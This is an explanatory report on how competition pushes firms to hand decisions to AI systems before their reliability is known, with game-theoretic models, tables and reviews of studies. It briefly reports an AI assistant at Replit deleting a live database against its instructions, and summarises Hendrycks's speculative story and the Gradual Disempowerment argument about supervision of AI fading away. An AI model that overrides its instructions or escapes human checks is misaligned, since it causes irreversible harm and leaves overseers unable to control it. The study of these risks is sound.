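# When Competition Pushes Firms to Hand Decisions to AI That Is Not Yet Reliable

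## What it means for a firm to be forced to rely on AI

Companies increasingly let artificial intelligence (AI) systems make decisions and act on them without an employee checking first. For example, a system may issue a refund, change the code behind a live website or send an order to a stock exchange. This saves wages and time, but an error can reach customers, patients or markets before anyone can catch it. Some firms do this before they know how often the system will fail, and some of their managers say that competitors left them no choice.

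A firm that says competition forced it to rely on AI may be right. If it waits, it can lose business to rivals that do not, and that loss can outweigh the harm it avoids by waiting. The claim may also be an excuse, or an honest mistake about what rivals are doing. Which of these is true depends largely on the firm's market, and three bodies of work are relevant to this.

Industrial organization is the branch of economics that studies how a market's structure (how many firms it has, how large they are, and how easily new ones enter) affects firms' choices. Economists in this field rely heavily on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their view, a firm decides when to adopt AI based on what it expects to earn, given what its rivals may do.

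Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology, puts less weight on choice. Hannan and Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations* offered competition and selection as an alternative to the then dominant view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. It argued that organizations have strong structural inertia, meaning that they resist changes to their core structure and routines. Populations of organizations therefore change largely because new ones appear and old ones dissolve, according to Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990). An industry could come to run on AI without any manager deciding to switch, if new firms that use it replace old ones that don't.

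The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have too little reason to reduce harms to third parties, and that those that invest heavily in safety may lose ground to those that put speed first. This argument is mainly about AI developers. A hospital or freight company that buys an AI system faces a related choice between safety and speed, but it has to deal with the errors of a system that someone else built.

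### Delegation and advice

A firm delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the decision take effect without a person approving it first. If a person must approve it, the AI is only advising, however good its advice is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It credits human review of output before it takes effect with letting AI coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability. Without that review, every failure of the system is a failure of the service. The paper cites a case at the software company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

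There are many arrangements between pure advice and full delegation. Engineers have graded them at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes as the first of many such scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text. An operator directs everything. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives preferences and expertise while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

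A firm can therefore delegate one decision and keep another. If a purchasing agent picks suppliers freely but needs a signature before it pays them, the firm has delegated the choice of supplier and kept the decision to pay. Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A firm can limit a very capable system to giving advice, or let a weak one act without approval. So a better AI system does not by itself force a firm to delegate to it.

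Human review is a wider term than approval because it covers a person checking an AI decision soon after it takes effect as well as before. A bank both delegates and reviews if its AI system grants loans during the day and its staff check them each evening. Review can become a formality. Feng and colleagues warn of disengaged users who rubber-stamp what the agent presents. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

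A firm can in effect delegate work to AI without ever deciding to, even if its workers aren't careless. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker weighs the effort against a personal stake in the outcome, which may be smaller than the employer's. In one illustration, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. In this case, a worker who is poor at spotting AI errors and finds the manual work burdensome enough is still best off handing it over unchecked, which leaves the employer worse off.

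Surveys give a rough idea of how far firms have gone. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) describes an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief executives were comfortable using AI to inform major strategic decisions, and 48% believed that by 2030 AI could handle some decisions without human intervention. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) covers firms that already run autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of these firms let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A month is a short time for so many firms to change their minds, so part of the drop may reflect differences in who answered. But if the drop is even partly real, some firms that had planned to delegate found that they could wait.

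### Reliability, and two standards for too little of it

Reliability means how rarely a system makes a serious error under the conditions in which the firm uses it. The conditions matter because a good average on a standard test is little evidence of how the system will perform in them. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into four parts: whether a system does the same thing on repeated runs, whether it handles small changes in its instructions or surroundings, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run.

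Some things did improve, including how well the models' confidence matched their results, and the newest models broke fewer rules. The tests covered only general assistant work and simulated customer service. They are good evidence that a buyer cannot infer an error rate from an accuracy score, but much weaker evidence about any particular job in a bank or a warehouse.

People commonly use one of two standards to judge whether an AI system is too unreliable, often without saying which. Under one, the system is too unreliable if it makes more serious errors than the people or older system it replaces. The other compares the expected harm from its errors with the money it saves.

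Comparing an AI system's error rate with that of human workers can give a different answer from comparing the system's harms with its savings. Suppose that billing clerks make ten serious errors a year and an AI system makes twelve. The system does worse than the clerks, but if each error costs a few thousand dollars and the system saves a million, delegation is plainly worthwhile. Now suppose that the system makes only one error a year, but that error overcharges every customer at once. The system makes far fewer errors than the clerks, but the harm may still outweigh the savings.

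In this report, delegation to AI is premature when the expected harm from errors, to everyone affected, exceeds the saving. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause, counting only harm beyond what the old arrangement would have caused. This is an average, so it can mislead when the worst case is very bad. A system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine on average, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score.

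### Three meanings of "forced"

A manager who says the firm had to adopt AI may mean that waiting would have lost the firm money, or that it would have put the firm out of business. The manager may be right or wrong about either.

These claims need different evidence. Evidence of lost money would be profits moving from slow firms to fast ones. To show that a slow firm's survival is at stake, the losses must also be larger than it can absorb, which depends on its reserves and on how long the disadvantage lasts. Belief is the easiest to document but proves the least. In a survey about spending plans for 2026, the consultancy BCG found that 94% of chief executives would keep investing in AI at current or higher levels even if it did not pay off within a year. Executives in Western countries were less confident of a payoff than those in India and Greater China, and more of them said they were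 investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure. Both real competitive pressure and a fashion for AI would produce that pattern. These answers also concern investing in AI, which is a much smaller step than delegating decisions to it.

Expert opinion has a similar limit. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected market forces to push firms to release AI models even when the firms understood that serious harm was probable, and cited the car and chemical industries as precedents. The respondent was predicting how AI developers would behave, not measuring anyone's losses.

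In the rest of this report, "forced adoption" means adoption that a firm would avoid if its rivals also held back, but that becomes profitable once they might not. A firm that delegates because doing so is profitable whatever its rivals do is not forced, even though it may do a great deal of harm.

### The adoption condition

A small example makes the definition exact. Its figures are invented, in millions of dollars, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Two identical firms each decide whether to delegate some critical decision to AI for the coming year. Five quantities matter:

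- *s*, the yearly saving from delegation, is 2.
- *d*, the profit that moves from a firm that waits to one that adopts, is 3. This is the cost of being late.
- *p*, the chance of a serious error in a year, is 1%.
- *H*, the harm that such an error does, is 400.
- *b*, the share of the harm that the firm itself bears, is 1, meaning all of it.

A firm that adopts expects to lose *b* × *p* × *H*, or 4, to errors. If neither firm adopts, each gets 0. If only one adopts, it saves 2, takes 3 from its rival and expects to lose 4 to errors, for an expected gain of 1, while its rival loses 3. If both adopt, neither takes anything from the other, and each gets 2 − 4 = −2.

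| The firm's expected result | Rival waits | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0 | −3 |
| Firm adopts | +1 | −2 |

In either column, a firm does better by adopting, since it gets +1 instead of 0, or −2 instead of −3. Both firms therefore adopt and lose 2, when both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same structure when firms replace workers who are also customers, and notes that each firm's best choice stays the same even if all the firms agree that restraint would raise profits.

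The general rule follows from the table. Whether the rival waits or adopts, adopting beats waiting by *s* + *d* − *bpH*. So a firm adopts whenever

*bpH* < *s* + *d*.

This is the adoption condition. Both firms would prefer that neither adopt when *bpH* is greater than *s*. They are in the trap when both conditions hold, which means *bpH* is between *s* and *s* + *d*. In the example, 400 × *p* must be between 2 and 5, so *p* must be between 0.5% and 1.25%. Below 0.5%, delegation is worth its risks. Above 1.25%, errors cost so much that each firm waits even if its rival adopts. The width of the trap depends on the cost of being late. A monopolist is never in the trap because it has no rival to lose business to.

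The −2 is an average of two very different outcomes. When both firms adopt, each has a 99% chance of ending the year 2 million dollars ahead and a 1% chance of ending it 398 million behind. The chance of ten years in a row without a serious error is about 90%, so a manager who judges by results so far will usually conclude that the system works. The need to survive can also favor adopting. A firm with 2.5 million in reserve that waits while its rival adopts will run out of money within the year, while one that adopts will most likely survive.

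### When other people bear part of the harm

We have assumed so far that the firm pays for all the damage, but often it will not. An externality is harm that a firm's choice causes to others, such as an injury to a patient whom a hospital never compensates or to a driver hit by an automated truck. Bankruptcy also creates externalities, since a firm worth 50 million cannot fully compensate 400 million in harm.

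If *b* falls to 0.5, outsiders bear half the harm, and each firm now adopts as long as 200 × *p* is below 5, which means *p* below 2.5%. For society as a whole, the total harm still exceeds the saving once *p* passes 0.5%. The 3 million that moves between the firms doesn't change this, because one firm's gain is the other's loss.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Saving exceeds total harm | Firms gain, society loses | Firms trapped, society loses | Firms wait |
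|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | *p* below 0.5% | never | 0.5% to 1.25% | above 1.25% |
| Half | *p* below 0.5% | 0.5% to 1% | 1% to 2.5% | above 2.5% |

In the bottom row, delegation between 0.5% and 1% is premature, but rivalry does not cause it. Both firms gain from delegating, a monopolist would do the same, and competitors would not sign a pact to hold back. Above 1%, the externality and rivalry together drive premature delegation. More firms can make this worse. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that when actors share a fixed harm, each benefits less from its own restraint as their number grows, while the temptation not to hold back stays the same.

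In real markets, a firm rarely knows *p* in advance, but it may learn it by watching others adopt first, which is a reason to wait. The risk that a rival will act first is a reason to adopt now, and acting early for that reason is called preemption. A firm that adopts late may suffer a single loss, or the loss may recur every year under what organizational ecologists call Red Queen competition, in which each firm's improvement pushes its rivals to improve, so a firm that stops improving falls behind.

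Most of the disagreement about forced adoption is over the size of these quantities. Someone who thinks a firm that adopts late loses its market for good will find far more traps than someone who thinks it can catch up in a year. It matters just as much who notices an error and who pays for it, because customers who notice can leave and courts can make the firm pay, while harm that nobody traces back to the firm costs it nothing. People also disagree about what counts as reliable enough, and in some trades the firm may not be the one that decides. A firm can keep *p* low with human review and with safety margins, which are the spare time, testing, staff or capital that keep an error from becoming an accident. Both cost money, and a firm left short of money by competition may cut them first.

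## The case that rivals leave a firm no choice

The adoption condition takes the cost of being late as given. Economists who think rivals can force a firm to adopt have tried to explain where that cost comes from and why it can outweigh a good reason to wait.

### The value of waiting, and how a rival erodes it

A firm that does not know how often an AI system fails can gain by waiting, because it may learn the failure rate. Take one of the two firms in the earlier example, which would save 2 million dollars a year by delegating and would lose 400 million to a serious error. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance of such an error is equally likely to be 0.3% or 0.8%. The expected harm is 1.2 million a year at the lower rate, which is less than the savings, and 3.2 million at the higher rate, which is more. The firm can delegate now for five years, with no way back once its staff have left, or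 it can use the system as an adviser for a year, learn which rate is right, and then decide.

If the firm delegates now, its expected harm is 2.2 million a year, which is 0.2 million more than it saves, so it expects to lose 1 million over five years. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first year. There is then a 50% chance that the system turns out to be the safer kind, in which case the firm delegates and gains 0.8 million a year for four years. Otherwise it never delegates. Waiting therefore gains the firm 1.6 million on average. The value of waiting is the difference between this and delegating at once, or 2.6 million. The example assumes that a firm learns faster than it realistically could. A year without an error is little evidence of whether errors come once in 125 years or once in 333, so a real firm would have to study near misses or other users' failures.

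The example now adds a rival in the same position. If only one firm delegates immediately, it takes a one-time 3 million in profit from the other. The table gives a firm's expected result over the five years, in millions.

| | Rival waits | Rival delegates at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | +1.6 | −1.4 |
| Firm delegates at once | +2.0 | −1.0 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Both firms delegate immediately and lose 1 million each, when each could have gained 1.6 million if both had waited. Neither waits, because being late costs 3 million and waiting is worth only 2.6 million. If being late cost only 2 million, both would wait.

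How much a firm loses by delegating too early depends heavily on whether it can reverse the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarizes the standard theory that when an investment is hard to reverse, the value of waiting rises with the cost of a mistake. If the firm in the example could return to its clerks after a year, delegating early would cost it only the first year's 0.2 million, since by then it would know as much as a firm that had waited. Fear of a rival would more easily push it to delegate, but the mistake would cost much less. For firms that buy AI, the decision is often only partly reversible, since they can cancel a software subscription in a month but can't rehire experienced staff that fast.

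Real firms also choose when to adopt, which can make the problem worse. Suppose each of two firms would do best to adopt in month 12 if it had no rival. If one plans to adopt then, the other can adopt in month 11 and take the business. The first firm can foresee this and would rather adopt in month 10, and so on. The dates stop getting earlier only when the loss from adopting too soon equals the gain from being first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms the threat of preemption leaves the leader no better off than the follower.

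Fudenberg and Tirole also found that this result does not hold in general for more than two firms. And if the gain from preempting a rival is small enough, both firms can adopt late in equilibrium, with neither able to do better by moving alone. Grenadier, Weeds, and Huisman and Kort later added uncertainty about the investment's value to such races, in work from 2002 and 2003 that Tan reviews. Weeds found that with enough uncertainty, both firms may hold back even though either could preempt the other. So a rival makes a firm hurry only if the rival can take something large and the firm expects to learn little by waiting.

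### When rivals turn savings into lower prices

Competition can pressure a firm even when there is no prize for being first. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) looked at five practices that many people condemn: child labor, corruption, very high executive pay, manipulated earnings and commercial ventures by universities. Shleifer argued that competition can spread these practices, which people usually blame on greed, even among owners who dislike them.

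Suppose an owner is willing to give up some income to avoid a practice. A rival adopts the practice and lowers its costs. When the rival then cuts prices, the owner has to match them and earns less. With less income, the owner is willing to give up less for good conduct and may adopt the practice too. If competition leaves no profit to spare, the owner must either adopt the practice or close.

Competition spreads conduct that saves money. Shleifer's example is corruption. A bribe that lowers a firm's taxes lets it charge customers less, so its competitors face pressure to bribe too. But a bribe for a permit the firm was entitled to anyway raises its costs, and the firm has a reason to complain to the police.

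Shleifer's reasoning, which was not about AI, also fits firms that buy AI, since they often buy it to cut costs. Suppose both firms in the example delegate and then compete until customers get the whole saving of 2 million a year. Each firm now earns no more than it did with its clerks, and also risks a serious error. But a firm that went back to its clerks would have to sell at the new price with the old costs, and would be 2 million a year worse off. This loss would recur every year, unlike the single loss in the preemption example.

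If this is right, firms with profits to spare should hold out longest. Shleifer thought protests could sway Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand name, more easily than they could sway a supplier without that extra profit. His essay supports its argument with examples but does not measure how much of any practice is due to competition. Some economists reply that competition leaves ethical conduct unchanged. Shleifer was hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for good conduct. But he doubted that customers would correct the problem any sooner, since "in the short run people want cheaper shoes".

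### When the whole industry shares the harm

*The AI Layoff Trap* calculates how much less reason a firm has to hold back when its industry shares the harm. The harm in the model is lost consumer demand, because laid-off workers have less to spend.

The model has *N* identical firms, each of which chooses the share *α* of its tasks to automate. Three other quantities matter:

- *s* is now the saving on a single task, meaning the wage minus the cost of the AI.
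- *ℓ* is the demand that the industry loses for each task automated.
- *k* measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate. Once a firm has automated a share *α*, fitting AI to the next task costs it an extra *kα*.

Consider a firm deciding whether to automate one more task. It saves *s* and pays *kα*. It also loses some revenue, but because the firms divide the market equally, only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost demand is its own. The firm keeps going until the next task would gain it nothing, which happens when *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0. Its automation rate is therefore

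*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost demand, and each would stop at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

The gap between the two rates is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. It is zero for a monopolist, because a monopolist bears the whole loss, and it grows with the number of firms.

In the paper's example, AI does a task for 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. As fractions of the wage, *s* is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, and *ℓ* is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.35. Setting *k* to 1 gives the following rates.

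| Number of firms | Share each firm automates | Best share for all firms together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 points |
| 7 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Very many | 70% | 35% | 35 points |

With very many firms, each automates at twice the rate they would choose if they cooperated. Better AI does not close this gap. In an extension of the model where AI also raises output, each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals. Because they all do this, none gains share and the gap widens.

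This result is about lost spending, so applying it to AI errors is an inference. It works only where the harm from one firm's error spreads across its industry. That could happen if one insurer's system wrongly refused thousands of claims and people came to distrust every insurer. The gap would disappear if customers blamed only the insurer at fault, because that firm would bear the whole loss. Even a monopolist would ignore harm that fell entirely outside the industry. The spending assumption also fits a whole economy better than a single trade, since few freight workers, for example, spend half their income on freight.

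Tan models an extreme case of shared harm, in which two rivals race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. If the winner's system goes badly wrong, it ruins both of them. Each developer faces this risk whether it deploys or waits while its rival deploys, so the risk does not affect its decision. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens this region, because it raises the standard that a system ought to meet but not the standard that developers apply.

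The argument assumes that the rival will deploy even if the firm holds back. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can stably hold back if the risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer's restraint can still change what its rival does.

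*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed. This is roughly because a firm's safety work makes a difference only if that firm wins, so a firm that expects a 50% chance of winning values safety more than one that expects a 10% chance. More rivals also make speed more valuable, since a firm without rivals doesn't need speed to finish first.

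The model also has a critical market size, above which firms cut safety so far that reaching AGI goes from an expected gain to an expected loss, yet they still race. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Some invented figures show how this can be rational. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the winner and that a catastrophe costs every firm 100. With few firms and a 5% risk of catastrophe, the winner expects 9.5 − 5, or 4.5. With many firms and a 15% risk, it expects 8.5 − 15, or −6.5. But a firm that lets a rival win expects −15, so it still does better by winning. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the industry is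 above or below the critical size.

Firms that buy AI are seldom in this position. If one hospital's diagnostic system fails, it harms that hospital's patients, and the hospital across town can avoid the same harm by not using the system. A large enough risk therefore still deters a firm from adopting AI. Their situation is closer to the one in the AGI models when these firms' systems trade with one another, or when one firm's failure can bring down others.

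### When checking costs more than it saves the firm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that, for a growing range of work, firms will find it too expensive to avoid the problem by checking the results of what they delegate. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying depends on people. In their model, the cost of verifying equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for it to become clear whether the result is right, divided by the expert's experience.

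The time it takes to find out whether a result is right varies widely. A programmer sees some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may need years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Until then, someone has to answer for a result that may be wrong, which is a burden even if the checking itself takes only an afternoon. More experienced experts judge faster, but their extra wages may exceed the value of the time they save.

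Catalini and colleagues define a firm's verification budget as the most it will pay to check the AI's work. A task enters their "runaway risk zone" when AI does it for less than a person's wage but checking the result costs more than this budget. Some firms will then deploy the system without checking its work, because they expect checking to cost more than the failures they would have to pay for.

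In the earlier example, delegating saves the firm 2 million. Suppose that the chance of a serious error is 0.8% a year and that the firm bears half the harm, so it expects to lose 1.6 million to errors. Checks that catch every error in time would cost 2.5 million, before counting the cost of keeping reviewers alert. Delegating with checks would leave the firm 0.5 million worse off, while delegating without them would leave it 0.4 million better off. The firm therefore delegates without checks, and society loses 1.2 million because the total expected harm is 3.2 million.

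This calculation doesn't involve a rival. The firm skips the checks because other people bear half the harm. If the firm bore all the harm and had no rival, it would keep its clerks. If it still bore all the harm but being late cost it 3 million, it would delegate and pay for the checks, since 2.5 million is less than the 3.2 million it would otherwise expect to lose. In this simple case, the firm delegates because of rivalry and skips the checks because of the externality.

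Catalini and colleagues expect the zone to grow. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so automating those tasks leaves fewer people who can verify work later. When experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data for its successor. Firms can cheaply use AI to check AI, but two similar systems are likely to miss the same errors.

Catalini and colleagues offer a theory and do not estimate how much work is in the zone today. Their verification budget can also change, because a firm will pay more for checking if the law or its insurer makes it pay for more of the harm. They point out that AI first spread in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits the theory, though these tasks may simply have been the easiest for AI to do. Of the three models from 2026, this one applies most directly to firms that buy AI, and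 they can test its prediction that unverified delegation will be most common where errors take longest to show.

### Do people rush when they have rivals?

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that competition lowers quality, though the evidence comes from science. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so quality can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion of the work.

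Hill and Stein used what a scientist could know about a protein in advance to predict how often other researchers would cite its structure. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry labs, those at the 90th percentile were over 60% more likely to be in a race with another team. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

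Important proteins might be harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at 4,219 structures from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall equally steeply with importance in both sets of labs, but it fell more steeply in the ordinary labs. On unimportant proteins, the two did about equally good work. Hill and Stein attribute the difference in how steeply quality fell to competition. They estimate that competition speeds up the most important projects by over four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider these estimates conservative because the genomics groups may feel some competition too.

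They also ran an experiment in which they asked structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and told the others that this was unlikely. Among the 309 who replied, those with a probable rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, and 5% to 10% fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. Replies from more than 8,000 researchers across a range of sciences showed a similar pattern.

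The scientists planned to cut about a third of their time but hardly any of their listed checks. They may have been reluctant to admit they would skip more. But if they answered honestly, rushing can lower quality while leaving the official procedure almost intact. A firm under pressure might likewise keep every step of its approval process for an AI system but give each step less time.

Other teams later redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between 2.3 and 6.6 billion dollars since 1971. A firm whose AI system has injured someone can't undo the injury by redoing the work.

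These findings apply better to firms that build AI than to firms that buy it, because a developer hoping to release a model first is like a scientist hoping to publish first. Hill and Stein point out that people have no reason to rush unless finishing second carries a real penalty. For a hospital or a warehouse that starts using AI a year after its neighbor, the penalty may be small, but someone would have to measure it. The repair costs do resemble the harm from a buyer's AI errors in that people who had not rushed paid much of them.

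In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea with a technology race game. They paired 338 people online and had each play a company. In every round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize, but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

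The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each person's taste for risk did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In one analysis, when the race was level and a player had just chosen the safe option, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

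Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was clearest after rounds in which both players had chosen the safe option, and even then it was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. Among players who had just chosen the unsafe option, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Searching data for patterns after predictions fail also makes chance findings more likely.

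Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a firm's AI errors often hurt others. The volunteers played companies developing a technology, so the game is again closer to building AI than to buying it. For a firm that buys AI, the copying is the more relevant result, because its managers often can't tell how far behind they are but do hear when a competitor has handed a decision to AI.

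## What selection among firms rewards

In the models described so far, managers at each firm weigh what the firm would gain by adopting AI against what it would lose. But competition can change an industry even if managers never make that calculation, or make it badly, because firms with costlier practices close and the others remain.

Alchian (1950) presented an early version of this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He argued that managers who can't foresee the results of their choices have no way to maximize profit, so economists should look instead at which firms end up making one. Whatever their managers intended, profitable firms survive and those that lose money disappear. In one illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic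 will be, even though the drivers didn't know which road had gas when they chose.

A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals. If no firm in an industry delegates a decision to AI, they can all keep leaving it to their staff indefinitely. Selection for delegation starts only when one of them tries it. Alchian also warned that asking managers about their motives reveals little about selection. After wages rise, every employer might truthfully say that the increase had not changed how many people they employed, but firms with fewer workers relative to their capital would still have lower costs and be more likely to survive. Surveys that ask chief executives why they invest in AI therefore also reveal little about selection.

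Selection also rewards luck. Alchian thought that greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of careful people who gather facts. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and one player in each would have led the whole time by luck alone. A firm that has delegated decisions to AI for ten years without a disaster may also have been lucky.

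### The case that selection favors less supervision

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems themselves. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because companies adapt them to different uses, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that work. Competition among firms therefore affects which AI systems spread.

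Hendrycks tells what he calls a speculative story about how supervision could disappear. At first, a company carefully checks what its AI system produces. After months or years without needing to correct it, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the system vaguer goals, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose out to those that don't. Systems with looser rules also have an advantage, since a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.

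In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, possibly until they can no longer compete. Some of their reasons don't depend on how well AI makes decisions. Firms pay payroll taxes and follow labor laws when they employ people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Firms also have less reason to train people for a task they expect to automate, which makes automation still more likely.

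Neither work measures how long cautious firms survive. Hendrycks's evidence that competition has eroded safety concerns the design of AI. The chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, while later systems learned for themselves and are harder to understand. This is evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that any firm closed because it supervised its AI too closely.

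Both works also assume AI that mostly makes better decisions than people do. In Hendrycks's story, companies delegate because AI is cheaper and more reliable than their staff, and the danger comes from systems whose goals differ from their owners'. The argument extends to AI that is not yet reliable only if cautious firms fail before errors bring down the reckless ones.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that speeds the process up, and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that new technologies provoke. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Neither side estimates how strong the resistance would be. If it were strong enough, a firm could win customers by supervising its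 AI, and selection would favor caution.

### When errors are rare and large

An invented example shows how selection can favor premature delegation. An industry has 200 firms, each worth 50 million dollars. Half of them delegate a critical decision to AI, which saves each firm 2 million a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of an error that does 400 million in harm and closes the firm. The other half leave the decision to their staff. Each year, 10% of the remaining cautious firms close because their rivals can undercut them. No firm changes its approach, and no new firms enter.

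As in the first two-firm example, the expected harm is twice the saving. The table shows how many firms of each kind are left on average.

| Years | Cautious firms left | Reckless firms left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 95 |
| 10 | 35 | 90 |
| 20 | 12 | 82 |

After ten years, the reckless firms have saved about $1.9 billion and caused about $3.8 billion in harm, yet they make up 72% of the industry. None of the reckless firms still open has ever had a serious error, so a newcomer who asked other firms about delegation would hear that it works.

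If each error did ten times as much harm, every number in the table would stay the same, because a firm can close only once. Selection depends on how often errors close firms, so it does little to remove a practice whose errors are rare, however much damage they do.

The result depends heavily on how fast the cautious firms fail. If only 0.5% of them closed each year, 95 would be left after ten years, compared with 90 reckless firms. Selection would then favor caution, but so slowly that most of the reckless firms would still be serving customers a decade later. The cost of being late therefore affects selection too, but only if it is large enough to close firms.

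The example also assumes that errors strike firms independently. Selection can't separate good firms from bad ones when they share the same flaw. If all the reckless firms bought the same AI system, so that any flaw in it would hit them all at once, there would be a 90% chance that all of them would still be open after ten years and a 10% chance that none would.

Firms can also learn from each other's disasters, though the example assumes they don't. With 100 reckless firms, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a serious error in the first year. With only ten, the chance is about 10%, and the industry is more likely than not to go five years without a serious error. Firms in a small industry may therefore get no warning until most of them have delegated. Firms in an industry of any size get no warning if errors stay hidden. Errors in stock trading are hard to hide, and one in 2012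 soon led to the trading firm Knight Capital losing its independence. But an insurer might wrongly refuse claims for years before anyone noticed a pattern.

### Red Queen competition among banks

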